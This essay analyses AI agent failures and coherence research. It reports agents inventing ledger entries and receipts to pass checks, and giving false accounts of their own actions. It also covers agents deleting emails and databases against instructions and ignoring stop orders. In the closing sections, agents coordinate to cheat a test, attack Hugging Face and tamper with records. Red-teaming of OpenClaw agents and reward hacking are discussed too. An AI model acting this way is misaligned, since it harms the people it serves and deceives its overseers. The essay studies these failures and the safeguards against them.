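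The best models did well in the first months, but their errors built up over the year. This is likely in bookkeeping because each month starts from the previous month's balances. If an agent makes a $500 error in January and never finds it, the accounts are still off by $500 in December. If it makes another $500 error in the same direction every month, they are off by $6,000. An agent tested only on January would have appeared highly accurate.

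When their totals didn't match the bank's, some models also brought in unrelated transactions or made up entries to close the gap. This achieves the agent's goal of passing the check, but it destroys the evidence that something was wrong and makes the original mistake harder to find the following month.

Compulsory checks helped Claudius because looking up the price of a cube was the easiest way to comply. When $500 is missing from the accounts, however, inventing an entry takes far less work than searching a year of transactions. The company would be better off if the agent left the gap open and reported it, but an agent will do that reliably only if closing the month's books with a reported discrepancy counts as acceptable.

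## Incident reports: runaway bills, bad invoices and deleted data

Researchers choose the problems an agent will meet in a benchmark or simulated shop, but a company that uses an agent on its own accounts discovers problems as they happen and loses real money to the agent's mistakes. Reports of these losses show how agents fail in ordinary use, but they are a poor sample because people seldom write about runs that went well. The writers also often can't name the company involved.

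### A $50,000 loop

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security subsidiary Mandiant. With no attacker involved, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to other software) in less than an hour, running up about $50,000 in cloud charges.

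Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives more detail, which he attributes to the same report:

1. A global financial-services firm, which he doesn't name, set the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent could both read and change the firm's billing databases.
2. The agent came to a record with a corrupted null value. (A null value normally marks a field as empty.)
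3. It called a formatting tool to deal with the record, and the tool failed.
4. It tried to correct the record itself, failed, and tried again, with more paid calls each time.
5. Before anybody caught it, it had also disrupted live business transactions.

Help Net Security doesn't mention the null value, so the trigger rests on Churchill's retelling.

The calls averaged about $3.33 each, and the agent made more than four per second. That is very fast for a model that reads each result before writing the next request, so the agent may have sent many calls at once or started a script that did.

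The stopping rule for the invoice agent gives a rough idea of how far this one overshot. After *n* failures, another attempt at a price of *c* is worth making only if the value of success, *V*, satisfies *V*/(*n* + 2) > *c*, which is the same as

*V* > *cn* + 2*c*.

Since *cn* is the money spent so far, the agent should stop once that amount plus the price of two more attempts exceeds the value of success. Past spending matters only because it measures how often the agent has failed. By the end, correcting one record would have had to be worth about $50,000 to justify another attempt. This figure is the same whether the agent made 15,000 attempts of one call each or 1,500 attempts of ten calls each.

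Neither Churchill nor Help Net Security reproduces the agent's instructions or logs, so we can't tell which input to the rule was wrong. The agent may never have seen a price, it may have expected every new correction to work, or it may have had no way to pass the record to a person. Churchill's explanation that nobody had told the agent what "too far" looked like is plausible, but it is his interpretation.

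### Invented restaurants

An agent can also keep working despite bad data, without getting stuck in a loop. Ugochukwu (2026), in *I Watched an AI Agent Fabricate $47,000 in Expenses Before Anyone Noticed*, describes an expense system he reviewed at a financial technology company in Austin. When the agent couldn't read a receipt because the print had faded or the photo had glare, it made up a restaurant instead of asking someone to check the receipt. One invented restaurant, "The Riverside Bistro", had the address of a parking garage. After three weeks, the company's accountant found 340 invented entries totaling just over $47,000.

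A spending cap would not have caught this, because inventing a restaurant takes no more calls than reading a receipt correctly. Some models in AccountingBench failed similarly, by making up transactions.

The $47,000 may not be a loss, either. According to Ugochukwu, the agent generated plausible receipt details for a given amount. Employees may therefore have spent the money, an average of $138 per entry, at real restaurants whose names the agent got wrong.

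Outsiders can't check this account because a confidentiality agreement prevents Ugochukwu from naming the company. He also gives 340 as the number of bugs that an agent misclassified at a different unnamed company, and he predicts a major public failure "in 2025" in an article published in February 2026. The repeated number may be a coincidence, and the prediction may be left over from an old draft. Still, the story is more useful as an example of how an agent can fail than as evidence of what the failure cost.

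*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) cites a financial incident that readers can trace to a numbered complaint on the developer site GitHub. A user asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to close one cryptocurrency position. According to the complaint, the agent also moved about 1,446 USDT (a digital currency pegged to the dollar), nearly the whole available balance, from one of the user's wallets to another. This is only one user's account, and the user kept the money.

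### Would a person have stopped?

Ugochukwu also describes agents at a company in Boston. One sent requests to an outside service until the company's checkout failed for 90 minutes, and another swapped the payment methods of three customers by mistake. "A human would have stopped after the first error," he writes, but he offers no evidence about how people behave. His other cases suggest that people miss errors too. In Austin, nobody noticed the fake restaurants for three weeks. The agent that misclassified bugs had learned to do so from engineers, who gave low priority to serious bugs that were hard to reproduce.

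Businesses also paid the same invoice twice long before AI agents existed. This can happen when a supplier sends a reminder that looks like a new bill, or when two departments enter the same bill. Accounting programs commonly check for repeated invoice numbers, but a program that looks only for exact matches will pay both "INV-104" and "INV104". Firms that sell tools for catching duplicates publish estimates of how often businesses pay twice, but these firms benefit when the estimates are high.

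A fair comparison of agents with human clerks needs to consider both how many mistakes each makes and how much each one costs. Suppose a clerk makes ten unrelated mistakes in 10,000 invoices, at $200 each, and costs the company $2,000. An agent that makes one mistake but repeats it on 50 invoices before anybody notices costs the company $10,000.

In the $50,000 case, a person would very probably have stopped sooner, though perhaps not because of better judgement. A clerk making one attempt a minute would need more than six working weeks to make 15,000 attempts, and a colleague would have questioned the work before then.

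### A lost instruction and a deleted database

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety director at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that connects a model to a person's messages, files and other programs. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the agent had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the scaffold shortens earlier text to make room in the context. Her instruction to wait was lost in the process, and the agent began deleting emails.

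One of the agent's commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., then ran to her computer to shut it down. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* puts the number of deleted emails in the hundreds.

The missing instruction explains why the agent started deleting emails. Even an idealised rational agent might have deleted them if it believed that Yue wanted a tidy inbox and had no record of her asking it to wait. But compaction doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she objected. The scaffold may have held back her messages until a series of commands had finished, or the model may have read them and carried on, and her screenshot doesn't show which.

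Two months later, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's live database and then its backups within seconds. Halamish and Tokarev report that the agent overrode explicit safety instructions. They say it deleted the data because that was the fastest way to finish the task. That may be right, but an agent that mistook the live database for a test copy could have run the same commands without trying to save time.

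The PocketOS agent broke its instructions, while Yue's instructions had vanished from the agent's context. Both agents were able to delete data, and written instructions did not stop them.

### Two weeks of trying to break agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) documents its cases much better, with links to the chat logs and the agents' session logs. For two weeks in February 2026, 20 AI researchers tried to make a group of OpenClaw agents fail, interacting with them by email and on Discord. Each agent had its own virtual machine, where it could run any command and rewrite its own instructions. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

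In the first case, a researcher gave an agent called Ash a fictional password to keep secret and then asked it to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it looked for alternatives and proposed resetting its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this twice, and Ash went ahead. Ash lost access to its mail and its owner had to set everything up again by hand, but the email was still on the provider's server.

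The reset was a bad choice no matter how much the secret was worth, because it was certain to do harm and had no chance of working. Wiping the mail program on one machine doesn't remove a message stored on another. Ash could have asked the researcher to change the password. Shapira and colleagues think Ash didn't understand how its action would affect the rest of the system, including the owner who relied on it.

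The researchers also tried to trap agents in endless loops, but most of the loops ended. Ash, told to check its files until nothing changed, stopped after about three minutes. Two agents told to answer each other's messages continued for about an hour, designed a protocol for working together, and then stopped by themselves. The experiment was inspired by an earlier incident in which an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut one of them down. It later emerged that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages, so the owner had intervened too early.

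Ordinary scripts were harder to stop. A researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and to watch for it going stale. Ash started two background scripts that would run forever and said the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly predicted wasted resources and trouble shutting the scripts down, but it left the first two running and offered to build a larger version. Similarly, GPT-5.5 often recognised an obstacle in the command-line tests without properly abandoning the task. With scripts, there is the further problem that no model reads the results, so the agent never reaches a point where it might decide to stop.

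A few days before the loop experiments, a researcher who said he was upset that Ash had published his name pressed it for one concession after another, and finally told it to leave the server. Ash agreed and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it kept replying to each new message because its scaffold gave it no way to ignore them.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out what could go wrong and did not estimate how often it does. They gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw's default settings allow and, against its security advice, let people other than the owner talk to them. Despite this freedom, the agents rarely acted on their own initiative and usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to work autonomously. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with the idea of a relentless optimiser.

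### Apologies and false reports

After the inbox deletion, Yue's agent acknowledged that it had broken her instructions and apologised, according to Particle.news. Readers could easily take such a message for a confession.

But a model writing an apology works from the text in its context, which in this case would include a list of deletions and several angry messages. It has no record of the computation that produced the earlier commands, except for any reasoning it wrote down at the time that is still in the context. If compaction had removed Yue's instruction, the agent may have learned that it had broken one only from her complaint. Developers also train models to give answers that people find acceptable, and an upset owner will usually find an apology more acceptable than "the cause is unknown".

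Researchers could test how reliable these explanations are by showing a model a log of another model's deletions, presenting them as its own, and asking why it made them. If it apologised and gave a motive just as confidently, that motive could not have come from memory of the decision.

Agents get simpler facts about themselves wrong too. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret when the email was still in the mailbox. After publishing a researcher's name, it told him that the record of him was gone, though the conversation in its context still contained everything. Another agent, Flux, mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself. Cohesity's *When AI agents go rogue*, a software vendor's blog post, advises companies not to treat an agent's account of its actions as evidence by itself. The commands the agent ran and the exact text the model received before each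 one would be better evidence. An agent's apology can still help investigators decide where in those records to look.

### Counting incidents without counting runs

To count incidents, Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data-security company Cyera, collected 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. The reports came from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and online discussions. They had Claude Opus 4.7 clean and group the reports, then reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 verified incidents that mattered to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system did harm in a company's live systems with no attacker involved.

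The figures in the breakdown are inconsistent. The three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. The text lists 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm, while the chart shows 69 and 10. Deletion is the most common kind of damage on either count, and most deletions were by coding agents that could run destructive commands without asking anyone. But Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that dramatic, public incidents are more likely to end up in their data, so they may have missed less noticeable errors, such as an invented restaurant.

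They also found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp increase. They attribute the increase to companies giving agents more freedom to act, but more agents and more people reporting on them would have the same effect. If reports triple while the number of runs grows tenfold, each run is 70% less likely to lead to a report.

Without a count of uneventful runs, nobody can infer how often agents fail, whether they are getting worse, or whether they fail more often than the people they replace. The $50,000 loop costs an average of $50 per run if it happened once in 1,000 runs, but 5 cents if it happened once in a million. A company that saves $1 on every run should keep the agent only in the second case. Incident reports also leave out agents that met a corrupted record and asked for help, so they can't show whether agents usually carry on.

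Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* gives the total number of test runs as well as the number of incidents, which is rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model attacked real systems. These were hacking tests without the usual safeguards, so we can infer little from the rate about an agent that sorts invoices. Models can also differ in when they stop. One broke off its attack after concluding that the target was real. Another considered that it might be attacking the real world, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation.

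### When persistence pays

Retrying after an error is often the right thing to do. In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Doug had learned, with human help, to download research papers, and shared its method with another agent, Mira. The method failed at first because Mira's machine was set up differently. The two agents worked out the difference and adapted the instructions over several rounds until the downloads worked.

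An agent can reasonably continue through much longer runs of failure if success is valuable enough. Suppose an agent working on an open mathematical problem has tried 650 ideas without success, at $3 each. By the rule above, it should try another if a solution is worth more than 652 × $3 = $1,956, and an important theorem is worth more than that. Different ideas also fail for different reasons, so 650 failed ideas are weaker evidence against the next one than 650 failures of the same search would be. An observer therefore can't tell from the number of attempts alone whether an agent is in this position or stuck on a corrupted ledger entry.

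### Limits outside the model

A spending limit in the scaffold can prevent a runaway bill without anyone having to diagnose the model's error. Before each paid call, the scaffold adds the call's price to the total so far. If the result exceeds the limit, it refuses the call and alerts a person. The agent then can't overspend, even if it is too optimistic about the next attempt, places a very high value on success, or has never seen a price. Halamish and Tokarev use $200 as an example of what an incident might cost with a limit. At the average price and speed of calls in the $50,000 loop, a $200 limit would have ended it after 60 calls, or about 14 seconds.

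An agent's remaining budget has to be checked before each call. Churchill points out that a dashboard only shows money already spent, and Wiggers, in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, reports that cloud bills lag about a day behind an agent's spending. In one incident he describes, an agent set up $6,531 worth of oversized infrastructure in 24 hours. Agents that run in parallel also need to share one total. If 100 calls each check the same balance at once, all of them may go through, even if their combined cost exceeds it.

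Many people mistake a budget alert for a spending cap. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* explains that Google Cloud customers can set budget alerts, which notify them of spending, while users of Google's AI Studio can set quotas, which limit the number of requests. Multiplayer.it's *Google Cloud* reports that an attacker sent more than 60,000 requests through an old service belonging to Jesse Davies, a software founder with a budget of A$10, and ran up A$25,672.86 in charges overnight. When the charges passed $1,000, Google's ordinary billing software automatically raised his maximum from $2,000 to at least $20,000, without a language model making any decisions.

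The right spending limit depends on the task. Under the invoice agent's assumptions, it should be close to the value of success, so $200 would be generous for a $40 invoice and far too low for the mathematician. An agent that reaches the limit should be able to ask for more, as long as someone else decides whether to approve it.

Deleting a database costs almost nothing, so a spending limit won't prevent it. The equivalent safeguard is a scaffold that blocks any deletion until a person approves it. Churchill recommends something similar for accounts, where the agent prepares a correction and a person or a second check applies it. With an approval step like this, the loss of Yue's instruction from the context would not have mattered. But the approval has to come from the right person. Ash asked for confirmation before wiping its email setup and got it from someone who didn't own the account.

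## Comparisons across model generations: does behaviour become more coherent?

Safety arguments that assume a rational agent are mostly about systems more capable than today's, so the clumsiness of current agents doesn't refute them. An agent that wipes its own email setup to get rid of one message is optimising poorly, but later models may do better. In the vending-machine simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet once closed its business because of a late delivery. By 2026, Claude Opus 5 could run a harder version at a profit for a simulated year.

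Whether models become more coherent as they become more capable depends on what researchers measure. A model can rank outcomes more consistently than a weaker one and still make less predictable mistakes. Most of the studies compare stronger and weaker models available at about the same time, so they give only indirect evidence about changes between generations.

### Fitting a utility function to 500 outcomes

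*Utility Engineering* tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question asked a model which of two outcomes it would prefer, and the model could reply only with "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and pooled the answers. They asked about only some of the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value and that they had rarely compared.

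Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average. If *x* and *y* have average utilities μ(*x*) and μ(*y*) and variances σ²(*x*) and σ²(*y*), the chance that the model picks *x* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time. No choice of averages can make A likely to beat B, B likely to beat C, and C likely to beat A. The more circular a model's preferences are, the worse the formula fits its answers.

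The fit improved with capability, measured by scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Circular preferences among three outcomes became rarer, falling below 1% for the largest models. Random answers would produce them 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Stronger models also valued gambles closer to the expected utility of their outcomes, even when they had to judge the odds themselves. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

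A model's values can be coherent and still be bad. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models assigned lower utility to having their preferences reversed in future, which resembles the goal-protecting drive that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, though the researchers don't claim that present models resist such changes. Larger models also assigned lower utility to outcomes that would give an AI power through force.

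As models became more capable, their choices between money now and money later came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a payment falls steeply at first and then more slowly. This fits the rational ideal badly, because preferences can reverse as time passes. Suppose a model values a payment due in *t* months at its amount divided by 1 + 0.1*t*. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in six months, because the later payment is worth only 1,500/1.6 = $937.50 to it. If both payments are two years further away, they are worth $294 and $375, so it plans to wait for the $1,500. Once those two years have passed, it will prefer the $1,000. *Utility Engineering* takes the curve as a sign that these models care a lot about the distant future, but such reversals are also a well-known inconsistency in human choices.

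### Do the preferences depend on the question?

A utility function fitted to answers in one format may reflect the format as much as the model. The choice experiments provide evidence for this concern. GPT's budget decisions were sensitive to the prompt, and conversational models changed their choices when two gambles swapped places.

The researchers anticipated the objection and repeated the questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, different phrasings, and labels such as "Red" and "Blue" instead of "A" and "B". They also inserted the questions into long logs of software work. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all versions.

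This is good evidence that the preferences don't just result from the wording, but weaker evidence that they don't result from the format, because every version made the model choose between two labelled options. Forced choices also hide any preferential gaps of the kind Thornley describes.

Pooling the two orders can also hide a model's tendency to pick whichever outcome comes first. If the model always does this, its pooled answers split evenly and the fitted utilities show indifference. A company whose agent sees the options in a single order will get a firm choice that the utilities don't predict, so pooling makes the average ranking more reliable than any one decision.

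The trade between American and Japanese lives also shows how much the format can matter. *Utility Engineering* notes that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked outright, and concludes that the comparisons expose a hidden value. But one could equally say that the model answers differently when the question changes. To decide between these readings, researchers would have to test which answer predicts what the model does when, for example, it allocates medical supplies.

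### Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. He argued that pursuing only one well-defined goal constrains behaviour very strongly, and that this constraint should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

He tested the idea with a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 entities: famous people, other organisms, institutions and machine-learning models. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent by one group tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other.

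The survey's definition of coherence combined several criteria, including optimising a single fixed utility function and not undermining oneself. A thermostat does well on both. A large company has many goals, so it does badly on the first even if its departments work together smoothly. The survey may therefore show only that people attribute more complicated goals to more intelligent things. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* raises a different objection, that a system's influence over its surroundings matters more than its coherence.

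### Systematic and random mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team. They asked models the same question many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. The team's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. Suppose the right answer is 100:

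| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Squared error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 and 110 in turn | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 80 and 100 in turn | 90 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 99 and 101 in turn | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The models in the top two rows are equally wrong on average. But the model that always outputs 90 behaves as though it were aiming at the wrong number, while the one that alternates between 90 and 110 isn't consistently aiming at any number.

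Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs and questions about safety-related behaviour, such as whether a model wants to avoid shutdown. They collected about 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that was designed for probabilities.

Their clearest result was that variance accounted for a larger share of models' error as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions need more reasoning, so the team also controlled for difficulty by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were less consistent.

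Results by model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. However, these models always picked their most likely next output, so the variance came from starting them at different points, not from one model answering the same question in different ways.

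Averaging several of o4-mini's answers made variance inversely proportional to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Agents in the real world can rarely use this method, because an action such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

### Criticisms of the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, objects that error-incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model that makes almost no errors can still score close to 1 if those few errors are random, like the model that alternates between 99 and 101.

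The measure for software bugs shows how far this can go. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test in a share *p* of its runs. Its error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence on that test is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*) = *p*,

which is just the pass rate. A model that improves from passing 10% of the time to passing 90% of the time has become far more reliable, but its error-incoherence has risen from 0.1 to 0.9.

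The comparison of long and short attempts mostly avoids this problem, because the two groups had similar scores. Error-incoherence can distinguish models that have the same average score but fail in different ways. For example, a model that always passes one of two tests and always fails the other has an error-incoherence of 0, while a model that passes each test half the time has an error-incoherence of 0.5.

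*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the difference may come from the questions rather than the models. Perhaps only one or two of a question's four answers have a short argument in their favour, while all four have a plausible long one. Long attempts would then end in more varied answers whoever was reasoning. Another result in the Anthropic paper suggests that length itself isn't the cause. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model has lost track of the problem.

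RobertM also complains that the paper emphasised the few cases in which larger models were less coherent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, someone replying on the team's behalf counters that two of the paper's three main settings show a clear positive relationship. But those two are the 2023 survey and the imitation task, so neither shows that larger language models fail less coherently. In its revised summary, the team calls the relationship inconsistent, which is fair.

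In another reply, the team concedes that the word "coherence" caused confusion, since they had measured only whether errors agree across separate attempts, not whether the errors within one attempt fit together. This is a large omission for agents. Suppose an agent hides a failed test in one run and invents an invoice in another. The two runs disagree, so they count as incoherent under this measure, although the agent may have skilfully pursued a wrong goal throughout each run. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

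### Accidents or bad targets?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown.

They support this partly by arguing that systems which optimise a fixed goal are an extremely small fraction of all possible systems. RobertM replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet training produces those. The team's defender accepts this and says that every useful property takes work. The defender adds that developers train models to make fewer errors of any kind, without trying to influence whether the remaining errors are systematic or random.

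That answer works only if the training target is right. The paper divides bias into the model's departure from its training target and the target's departure from what people wanted. The team believe that their test tasks had well-chosen targets, so their measurements provide little evidence about bad ones. Where the target is bad, they expect its flaws to become the main source of bias as models improve, because a capable model will reliably do what its training rewarded. So they recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the intended work.

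The optimistic conclusion applies only to unintended goals on tasks with good targets, and it rests on models from 2025, so it does not show that a "hot mess" is harmless in general.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

An agent may also fail because it doesn't try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as

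(actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − random score).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's abilities should allow 18 cm, and it manages 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained 2 cm over random choice when its abilities should allow a gain of 3 cm. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

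To estimate those abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of the task separately. In one part, the model could measure a block with an unreliable ruler any number of times. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm for one measurement and 0.2 cm for the average of 16. All eight models took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it went ahead after one measurement and built a poor pair of towers.

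Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the researchers measured a lasting trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still fell short of full goal-directedness.

Taking one measurement could also be a reasonable shortcut. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, in which case the model is weighing the tower task against brevity. In another test, a tower of blocks falls down and the model can rebuild it or give up. The researchers treat rebuilding as a sign of goal-directedness, but persistence can also be a mistake, as when the invoice agent searches for a thirteenth time, so a high score doesn't show that an agent knows when to stop.

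The study dates from early 2025 and left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also searched for goal-related information inside the model. The agent it tested coped with changes that didn't affect the task's difficulty and with goals that required reaching other goals first, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. Neither study establishes a trend, though both found agents that pursue goals imperfectly even in simple environments.

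### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents pursued a goal with far more determination than any model building towers. They were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

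Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used the board. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with records of what they had done.

This is hard to describe as distraction, because the agents kept the same target for days, divided up work and adapted when something blocked them. They also disregarded limits on where they could act and whom they could contact. In an excerpt quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one agent calls another's activity malicious, and it refused to take part. So at least some of the agents had the information needed to foresee the harm.

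The incident shows that agents in 2026 can sustain a joint effort, which weakens any argument that language models are too incoherent to do so. However, a single incident can't show how common such behaviour is, and the investigators worked under terms that some readers considered too restrictive.

The message board also shows a gap in the hot mess argument, because random variation doesn't cancel out when agents copy whatever works. Suppose each agent, working alone, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a certain cheat. In separate runs, this would look like a rare random error. Among 1,200 agents, however, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, and once that agent posts the cheat, all the others can use it.

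### Good planning with a narrow target

An agent can plan well and still give too little weight to the harm it causes, because planning and valuing outcomes are separate parts of a decision. Suppose an agent would earn 60 points on a test by working honestly and 95 by cheating, but cheating would do harm to outsiders that people would count as 200 points. An agent that gives this harm a weight of *w* values cheating at 95 − 200*w*, so it cheats whenever *w* is below 0.175. If *w* is 0.1, the agent takes the harm into account but still cheats.

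A weaker agent with the same values would do no harm, because it would never discover the cheat. Better planning would make it dangerous without changing its values, and its preferences could satisfy every consistency condition both before and after. Coherence therefore does not prevent this kind of failure, and greater capability can make a small neglect serious. The profit-seeking agents that ignored refund requests may have had the same fault.

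The Hugging Face case was an accident in the sense that OpenAI hadn't intended it, but the agents' actions weren't random. Their attempt to alter records was strategic, because it makes sense only as a means to an end. That end may have been just to pass the test. A reader of an investigator's essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence suggests that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information had become a useful way to do it. This would explain what happened without assuming a lasting wish for power.

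If an agent's mistakes are random, a company can guard against them by running the agent again, comparing several attempts or having another agent check the result. None of these methods works well when the agents share a target that rewards cheating. Combining more attempts reduces variance but not bias, as in the experiment with o4-mini, and a checker that shares a message board with the other agents might start cheating too.

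Developers then have to find out where the target came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Developers could also give the same agents a test on which cheating earns nothing. Agents that cheated to raise their score should stop, while agents that had lost track of the task would have no reason to change.
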